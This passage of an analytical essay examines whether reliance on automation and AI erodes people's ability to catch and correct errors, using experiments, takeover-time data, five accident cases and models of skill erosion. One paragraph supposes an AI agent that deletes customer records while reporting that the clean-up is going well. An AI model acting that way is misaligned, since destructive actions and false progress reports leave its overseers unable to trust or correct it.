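In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people in the automated conditions had generally taken in the information but were worse at understanding what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people receiving an answer instead of working on the problem themselves. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose an established skill, so an operator can be slow to take over even with every skill intact.

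Researchers often put the two problems under one name. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, for example, uses "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the loss of both situation awareness and manual skill. The difference matters in practice because a good briefing can restore situation awareness in minutes but can't restore a skill that has faded over three years. Bainbridge's plant operators brought themselves up to date on the situation by coming in early.

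In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber later had 30 people do a more complex control task at various levels of automation, with several failures along the way. This time the level of automation had almost no overall relation to how well people performed after a failure (0.03), and awareness tended to be better at higher levels (0.60). Which part of the work the computer did mattered more, and people recovered worse when it had been carrying out the actions for them.

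### Pooling the experiments

The best-known attempt to find a general pattern is a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of one stage or takes on a later one. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2014 analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation should help while it works and do more harm when it fails, just as the tallest trees fall hardest.

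The table shows the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, in which more automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails, but only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found this. Ranks also show only the direction of the effect, so a hospital couldn't use them to work out whether more automation would slow its doctors by two seconds or two hours.

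The harm seemed greatest when a system went from informing people to choosing for them. In six experiments that included both kinds of system, the average correlation between this shift and performance after a breakdown was very strong, at −0.90. But judging by the figures for each experiment, only two of the six tested people after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. The idea is still plausible, because a doctor who sees a mark on a scan must decide what it is and what to do, while a doctor who receives a finished treatment plan can skip both decisions.

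### The nuclear operators who did not fit the pattern

Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts in the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined whether the pattern held for professionals, using licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with software that did progressively more of the procedure. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled a failure no worse, and their workload showed no clear change.

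Wickens and colleagues objected that the lumberjack effect concerns crews whose software breaks down or gives bad advice. In this case, a valve in the plant failed to close but the software kept working, and working software may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

They also questioned the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators did give worse ratings with more automation when the experimenters asked them directly about out-of-the-loop problems. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the failure. It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.

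In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict how operators will perform in a power plant by scaling up results from simple tasks.

The objection about the valve is strong and leaves the question open, as Wickens and colleagues accept. But it doesn't make experiments on students better evidence about professionals. Licensed crews also rehearse plant failures as part of their job. If automation did them no harm, one explanation is that these rehearsals had prepared them, which would be consistent with an argument about unprepared operators.

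### How long drivers take

Driving has produced far more data on takeovers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, the car drove itself until an alert or an event on the road required the driver to act. Each study measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button to take control. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average times, one for each group or condition, and compared pairs of conditions within the same study to isolate the effect of each factor.

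The overall average was 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 90 metres in that time. The table shows how much particular conditions changed the average.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
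| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An alert with sound, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for alerts with sound come from at most five studies each, but the results match the steps of a takeover fairly well. A sound helps people notice, traffic gives them more to work out, and a phone keeps their hands busy when they need to act.

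The average takeover time seems at first to count against premise 4. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that experimenters gave drivers about 6.4 seconds on average and that drivers took about three, so most people acted with time to spare. Drivers also took longer when they had more time. In one study they braked for a red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average, and in another, with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. A slow takeover may therefore show only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

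Takeover time was measured up to the driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one, so a driver who swerves into the next lane after two seconds has a good takeover time. Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Conditions that raised the average time usually widened the gaps between drivers too (the correlation was 0.82), so the slowest would tend to fall further behind. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, so results that include repeat attempts will underestimate how long a driver takes the first time.

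The studies also can't show how months of smooth automated driving affect a person. Almost all took place in simulators, and many didn't record how long the car had been driving itself. Findings are also mixed on whether drivers watch the road less when the car does part of the driving, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

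### Why takeovers come when the work is hardest

Bainbridge warned that automation can leave people with the hardest cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital's software reads 10,000 scans, of which 500 are hard to interpret. If it gets one easy scan in a thousand wrong and one hard scan in five, it will make about ten errors on easy scans and 100 on hard ones. The hard scans, one in twenty of the total, would account for about nine in ten errors.

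Self-driving systems also hand over control when they reach their limits, such as where lane markings disappear or a stationary vehicle blocks the road. A driver who takes over there has no stretch of easy driving in which to readjust.

However, cases that are hard for software aren't always hard for people. A doctor with recent practice might have immediately spotted the large bleed that the hypothetical hospital's software missed. In such cases, taking over may be easier than this calculation suggests. But the cases people must take over will still tend to be unusual, and an operator who has seen few ordinary cases lately is poorly prepared to judge them.

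Software companies are now creating these conditions for the engineers who keep their services running. AI tools can investigate an outage by checking alerts, reading system records and looking for recent code changes, and some can also apply the fix. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026), an engineer who once designed a self-repairing system at LinkedIn points out that people safely learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine outages. He predicts that the average outage will get shorter, but complex ones will take much longer to fix.

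The average time to fix an outage can fall even as severe outages take longer to fix. In a hypothetical company with 200 outages a year, ten are severe and take four hours each to fix, while the other 190 take half an hour each. The average is about 40 minutes. Then an AI tool starts fixing the routine outages in five minutes each. If ten engineers share the work equally, each now handles one outage a year instead of 20. Out of practice, they take six hours to fix each severe outage. The average still falls to about 23 minutes, although severe outages take 50% longer to fix.

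Total downtime in this example falls from 135 hours to about 76, so the company may be better off unless a six-hour outage does far more harm than many short ones. Kalache offers no data for his forecast, and his employer helped build a simulator for practising outages, which gives it an interest in the problem. An engineer may also learn little about a new kind of failure from restarting an overloaded server 19 times. AI tools may shorten severe outages too, by gathering evidence for the engineers even when the tools can't find the cause.

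### Errors that raise no alarm

Engineers usually find out about a severe outage quickly, because customers can't use the service. Participants in most takeover experiments also had something to signal the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 486 of the 520 average times came from drivers who received an alert, and the rest came from drivers who had an event on the road to react to. The pooled experiments on breakdowns tested people after the automation had stopped working altogether. We can learn a good deal from these experiments about how people respond to a failure they know about, but much less about whether they would notice a failure when the system appears to be working.

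A language model that invents a court case keeps working and produces a paragraph that reads like the one before. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that fluent, confident output creates an illusion of correctness, which leads people to accept flawed conclusions too early. They also argue that when several AI agents work together, one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can spread and become hard to trace. The paper reviews existing research and doesn't measure how often either problem occurs.

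In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who recognised a hidden defect usually went on to fix it, which suggests that fixing a defect depends heavily on noticing it. But the tasks were short and participants had a coding agent to help, so someone facing a larger program or an urgent deadline might do worse.

Premise 4 needs to be restated for much written work. A lawyer with a week to review a brief has ample time to look up a citation, and doing so takes little skill. The speed results from driving and the plant operator's lost manual skills therefore have little bearing on her case. The danger is that nothing will prompt her to look up the citation, however much time she has.

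AI agents that act on their own output can combine the two dangers. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting customer records while reporting that the clean-up is going well. The engineer in charge gets no alarm, as with the invented citation, and has as little time to react as a driver. Even a practised engineer who stops the agent within a minute of seeing something odd may find most of the records already deleted.

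## Accidents and near misses tested against the argument

Most of the experiments described so far lasted hours or weeks. Accident records cover people who had worked with an automated system for months or years before they had to correct it. The five cases here come from aviation, driving and war. The first two involve ordinary automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. The other three involve AI, although people dispute whether it contributed to the harm in one of them.

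Each case is tested against premises 1 to 4: people had come to check less, errors or loose habits had built up unnoticed, the skill to step in had faded or never formed, and the operator couldn't correct the error in time. A premise counts as supported only if the record contains specific evidence for it, not merely because it would fit the story.

### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, later recovered the flight recorders from the seabed and reconstructed what happened in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

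Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and then the automatic throttle switched off, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. This was ordinary automation, and it handed control to the pilots when its data became unreliable, as its designers intended.

| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right took the controls and raised the nose. |
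| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display became correct again. The aircraft was still climbing. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound and went on for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept raising the nose. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The co-pilot lowered the nose, and the stall warning, which had stopped, started again. |
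| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. |

An aircraft stalls when the air meets its wings at too steep an angle for them to hold it up. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly did the opposite. The original fault was brief, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot switched off, more than three minutes before the crash. By then the aircraft was stalling, which the crew never recognised. The stall warning may have added to the confusion. It stopped while the aircraft was falling, because the measured speeds had become invalid, and came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose.

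The record does not support premise 1. The co-pilot took the controls at once, and his colleague named the problem within seconds. During the takeover, they noticed that something was wrong but failed to work out what it was, and then chose the wrong response, which strongly supports premise 4.

Premise 3 is harder to judge, because the pilots had practised part of what they needed. All three had some training on stalls and had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season, the two co-pilots in the six months before the crash. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their ordinary work would not have made up for the missing training. In the previous three months, the co-pilot at the controls had logged 191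 flying hours but made only eight take-offs and seven landings, so most of those hours must have been in the cruise, when the autopilot normally flies.

This looks more like a skill that never formed than one that faded. It also qualifies the reassuring result from Casner's simulator study, in which airline pilots still flew well by hand. Those pilots knew that the researchers were testing them, whereas *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reports that the Air France co-pilots were startled. The investigators later asked for training to prepare crews for "unusual and unexpected" events, according to Werfelman's *Expect the Unexpected* (2012). A pilot who knows that an exercise will cover lost airspeed has already done the first two steps of the takeover.

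The crash also had a latent condition, but it was a weakness in the equipment that the people responsible already knew about, not the kind of condition premise 2 describes. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France knew the probes had deficiencies and had begun modifying them two days before the crash. The European regulator had analysed earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the change compulsory.

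### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots down those it identifies as threats. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The software was ordinary automation. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

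In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before anything fired.

The second shootdown happened under that precaution. Radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none and homed in on the F-18. By Hawley's account, the officer either did not know the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. The commanders had added a human check without making sure the operators understood how it worked.

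Patriot is the best case for premise 1, although it was the Army as a whole that relaxed. Hawley writes that success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led to self-congratulation, then complacency, then unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, found in 2005 that the Army had trained the operators of 2003 to trust the software. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley adds that the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. A new operator can therefore be over-reliant from the first day if the organisation already is.

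The evidence for premise 3 is unusually direct. An Army briefing on lessons from the war said that officers had trained for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that "some skills necessary to maintain situational awareness have atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training. The remaining training was largely rote drills, and soldiers often moved to other jobs before they became expert. The skills faded, or never formed, because the Army stopped teaching and maintaining them, not simply because the machine did the work. Faith in the automation probably made it seem safe to stop.

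Premise 2 fits only in part, because some of the weaknesses were visible well before the war. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Anecdotal reports also described near misses in 1991. The problem built up for 12 years, but the people who ran the exercises could see it.

As for premise 4, the crews had little time or information. Data links between air defence systems were poor, and the task force noted that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". An Army board thought the officer in charge of the F-18 engagement had enough evidence to call it off after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair and doubted that the launch crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft.

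Better crew training might not have been enough to prevent the Patriot shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes them, along with other military accidents, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew needs the skill to question a display and enough information on it to see a reason for doubt. The task force also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

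### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. These facts come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

This was a failure of AI combined with ordinary rules about braking. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its engineers had not designed it to anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

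The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking suddenly for false alarms and to give the operator a chance to act. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it, which left the operator as the only remaining protection.

She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including 26.5 continuous seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

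The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That margin was narrow, since drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled took nearly three seconds on average to respond, usually with an alert.

Premise 4 therefore holds, but premise 3 does not. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed three weeks of training, including practice with dummies that moved like jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Nothing suggests she would have braked slowly if she had been watching.

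Premise 1 has more support, but the evidence is incomplete. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But the premise is that people check less *as* a system proves reliable, and nobody knows how closely she watched the road on her first trips. She may have grown complacent over nine months or watched television from the start. The car had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash.

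That same neglect is good evidence for premise 2. Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Other violations had probably gone unnoticed. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

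Uber had also removed protections one at a time, as happens in drift. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one because a new tablet had made it easier to take notes. It also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car could not prioritise competing brake commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory brakes avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those brakes could have made up for the inattention of the operator, who was there to back up the automated system.

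### The Chinese ship

The near miss at sea is much less well documented, because everything public about it comes from journalism. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on the report, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The claim was false. An analyst had used AI to help prepare the report and had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' summary of CNN's account, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

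*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that military aircraft were already in the air and that one source thought the incident had almost started a war.

On premise 4, the record counts against the argument, because somebody corrected the serious error before anyone boarded the ship. It was a close call, but a safeguard worked. How reassuring that is depends on the safeguard. If planners always recheck the evidence before such an operation, they would probably catch similar errors again. The next error might get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to have doubts and made a phone call. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how the error came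 to light.

It also does not explain how the analyst used the AI, so it is premature for Keating to call the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The AI could have invented the nuclear components, or the analyst could have given it bad information or misread a cautious answer. Automation bias would also require evidence which the analyst overlooked or could easily have checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers had always presented shaky information without explaining the uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from. Over-reliance could plausibly arise this way, even in someone who has never seen the system prove reliable.

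The public accounts contain no evidence about premise 3, and little about premise 2 except that the error got through at least one stage of review. A single false report doesn't show that false reports were building up.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Keating, the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the building as part of a naval facility.

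An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff later reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images, but did not update its entry.

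This is quality debt with the worst possible result. Someone had correctly identified and recorded the error, yet the false entry remained where people would rely on it. The record therefore strongly supports premise 2, but the debt did not come from AI. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 US government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

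The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The Decoder reports that Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Anthropic's Claude model. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

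A planner without AI who looked up the building in that database would also have found it listed as a naval facility. AI could still have contributed by producing so many targets that people had less time for each, or by making an old entry look freshly checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But US Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on this one. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

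The evidence for premise 1 consists of allegations. Even if they are true, people may have relied on the system for reasons other than its good record. Keating describes reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If people approve a system's output knowing it is wrong that often, time pressure or orders are more likely explanations than trust in its reliability.

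Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, gives premise 3 some support. He said the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. But he blamed the military's long focus on counterterrorism, which predates the use of AI to select targets. Premise 4 does not fit well, because the military had about seven years to correct the entry, and skill and speed mattered less than whether a warning reached the right screen.

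### The five cases side by side

| Case | Kind of system | 1. People check less | 2. Errors or loose habits build up unseen | 3. Skill fades or never forms | 4. Operator can't correct in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Ordinary automation | No. The pilots noticed at once. | Weak. The probe fault was known. | Partly. The co-pilots had not practised hand flying at high altitude. | Yes |
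| Patriot | Ordinary automation | Yes, mainly through Army training | Partly. Exercises had revealed some problems. | Yes, largely because of training and staffing | Yes |
| Uber | AI, with ordinary rules for braking | Partly. The operator wasn't watching, but may never have watched closely. | Yes | No | Yes, because she looked up too late |
| Chinese ship | AI-assisted report, method unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No. Somebody caught the error. |
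| Minab | AI-assisted targeting, role disputed | Alleged | Yes, in a database older than the AI | Partly, for reasons other than AI | Not shown. There were years to correct the entry. |

Only the Patriot record has evidence for all four premises, but the Patriot system was not AI. In Tempe, where AI was clearly involved and investigators published a full report, the operator's skill was not the problem. The two military cases from 2026 are closest to how organisations use AI now, but the public knows least about them.

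The table also shows that "the human failed to step in" is a poor diagnosis, because the cases needed different remedies. More simulator training might have helped the Air France co-pilots, but probably not the Uber operator, who already knew what to do and needed someone to notice that she was watching television. Neither training nor supervision of this kind would have put the analyst's note about Minab into the target database.

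### The objection from hindsight

A critic can reply that this exercise is too easy. Any large organisation has lapses in training, overdue repairs and staff who break rules. Investigators look for such weaknesses after an accident and find them, but they would have found many of them the day before.

Some invented figures show how serious this objection is. Suppose 100 organisations run similar automated systems, and 80 of them have let training slip. If training has no effect on accidents, about 80 per cent of accidents will still happen at organisations with poor training. If poor training triples the risk, the share rises to about 92 per cent. The chance that investigators studying five accidents would find poor training in every one is about 33 per cent if training makes no difference and 67 per cent if poor training triples the risk. Finding it in all five would therefore only double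 the odds that training matters, and the five real cases are less consistent than that.

Hindsight can also produce opposite lessons. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's Patriot with AEGIS, a comparable Navy system whose organisation tends to trust the human. They describe harm there caused by bias against the automation. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can blame whichever attitude the crew had towards the machine, trust or distrust. Early blame can also be wrong. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy first blamed the crew after the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

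Most of the successes that would balance these cases are missing. Speed probes had iced up on other aircraft before Flight 447, and those crews had got through it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that the cars routinely met jaywalkers, so the system or the person at the wheel must usually have coped. In Iraq, Patriot crews monitored airspace in which coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired at were friendly aircraft, which is an appalling rate, but there may have been millions of occasions when a unit could have fired at a friendly aircraft and didn't.

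A few successful takeovers do become famous. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not pass it on to his superiors. The Chinese ship incident became public only because people talked to CNN. Nobody can estimate from such cases how often people catch serious errors, because ordinary successes go unreported.

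The objection is weaker when someone recorded the problem before the accident. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the Army's plans for the automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the later investigation told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. An earlier warning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. It is still selective evidence, because people remember the warnings that came true, and nobody has counted the experts who predicted disaster for systems that then ran safely for decades.

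Investigators can also limit hindsight bias by asking what a competent person could have done with the information available at the time. In Tempe, the NTSB took into account that the car was finishing a curve when its sensors detected the woman, and that drivers seldom look outside their lane on a curve. It therefore started its shorter estimate 1.7 seconds later, when the car reached the straight section, and still found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. This supports the claim that inattention mattered in this crash, but it doesn't show how often inattention leads to crashes.

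Tests avoid the objection better than any accident report because they can expose problems without an accident. Hawley reports that crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes in later trials of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's testing director concluded from one trial that operating Patriot now took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

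## Whether the hidden risk outweighs the safety gained

Premise 5 is that the harm is large enough, relative to what the AI saves, to be worth spending money to prevent. Accident records can't settle this because they leave out the accidents that AI prevents. The premise can be true even if AI does more good than harm. A hospital may be far better off with its software than without it and still be right to spend money on keeping its doctors able to correct it.

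### How many errors get through

Per case, Naito's formula for the errors that reviewers miss becomes

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its overseers catch 90 per cent of the errors. One error then gets through in every 10,000 cases. A more accurate system is wrong only once in 5,000 cases, but its overseers have relaxed or lost skill and catch just 20 per cent of the errors. Now 1.6 errors get through in every 10,000 cases. The second system makes two errors in that many cases, so its overseers would have to catch half of them to match the old result.

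If a system starts making a fifth as many errors, its overseers can miss five times as large a share of them before the gain disappears. If it makes a tenth as many, overseers who used to miss 10 per cent could stop checking altogether, and no more errors would get through than before. Carelessness can therefore cancel out a modest improvement but not a large enough one, and the better the overseers were, the larger the improvement must be. If they used to catch 99 per cent of errors, the system would have to make a hundredth as many before they could stop checking without letting more through.

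The formula counts errors, but some errors do far more harm than others. In the example, 1.6 errors get through for every one that did before. People are still better off if the better system no longer makes the most dangerous mistakes and the average error that gets through does less than about 63 per cent as much harm as before. If overseers catch 70 per cent of the better system's errors, only 0.6 get through in every 10,000 cases, but total harm still rises if the average one does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as before. Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves people the hardest cases is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

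A software error can also affect many hospitals at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the invented hospital's software, and each finds 200 more bleeds a year because of it, or two million in total over ten years. Once in that time, a faulty update makes the software miss one large bleed a week in every hospital. The fault affects 1,000 patients if somebody notices it within a week, but 20,000 if it takes 20 weeks. On these invented figures, the hospitals are far better off with the software either way. But noticing the fault after one week instead of 20 prevents 19,000 missed bleeds, so it could be well worth paying to keep some doctors skilled enough to notice it.

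A shared fault does have one advantage over a thousand separate mistakes. Once one hospital spots it, engineers can withdraw the update everywhere.

### A model in which good results wear away skill

The formula takes the catch rate as given. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how a person's skill and reliance on AI change each other over many similar tasks. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates to an AI system of skill θₐ. They measure poor performance as a loss, (1 − skill)², so a perfect worker has a loss of 0. The two equations are

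dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is larger when people do more of the work themselves and when they have more left to learn. Δpθ is the decay of skill under delegation, and Δ sets its strength. The bracket in the second equation is the person's loss minus the AI's. People therefore delegate more when the AI does better than they would and less when it does worse, and κ sets how fast they adjust. The terms in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

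If an employer fixes the share of work that people delegate, their skill settles where learning and decay balance:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2, delegating 20 per cent of tasks leaves long-run skill at 0.67 and delegating half leaves it at 0.33. Delegating 80 per cent leaves it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 0.11.

When people adjust delegation for themselves, they nearly always drift to one of two extremes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. Between the extremes lies a saddle point, a combination of skill and delegation at which neither changes, but from which a small push usually sends the person towards one extreme or the other. The person's skill there equals the AI's, so they have no reason to delegate more or less. The level of delegation is the one that holds their skill steady:

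p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

With a decay strength of 2, a person can delegate a third of their work and stay level with an AI system of skill 0.5, but only about one task in 19 if the system's skill is 0.9. If they start by delegating more than that, they slide towards full delegation. The tipping point is lower still for beginners, and a better AI system lowers it for everyone.

Early results can hide the long-term harm of relying on AI. A beginner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 per cent of tasks to an AI system with a skill of 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone, so an employer would see the AI helping. But an identical beginner who works alone keeps improving. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the unaided beginner eventually overtakes the other for good, at the latest when their skill passes the AI's. By their equation, passing the AI takes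 about 15 times as long if its skill is 0.9 instead of 0.5. A better AI system can therefore look helpful for longer, and a trial lasting a few months could end before any harm appears.

The unaided beginner always does better in the end because the model assumes that practice leads to perfect skill. Real doctors level off, and an AI system may be better than they will ever be. A doctor who levels off at a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. Under full delegation, the loss is the AI's own, which is 0.01 for a system with a skill of 0.9. Patients would therefore do better with the AI, even though the doctor would have lost all skill.

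The model averages the AI's good and bad performances, so that comparison leaves out the times when the AI fails and somebody must take over. Suppose the AI also fails completely on some tasks, with a loss of 1, and nobody can catch the failure. It would still do better than the doctor unless it failed on more than about 3 per cent of tasks, or 0.3 per cent if each failure did ten times the harm. The case for preserving skill therefore depends heavily on how often the AI fails badly, which this model can't be used to estimate.

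### Why returning to unaided work can be harder than leaving it

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models why an organisation could find it difficult to go back to unaided work if AI disappoints. Each person in a large group works either with AI or without it. Unaided work is worth the person's own skill, between 0 and 1, while AI-assisted work is worth a fixed amount, b, whoever does it. Skill grows towards 1 with practice and fades towards 0 with AI use. People occasionally look at a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy one who is doing better.

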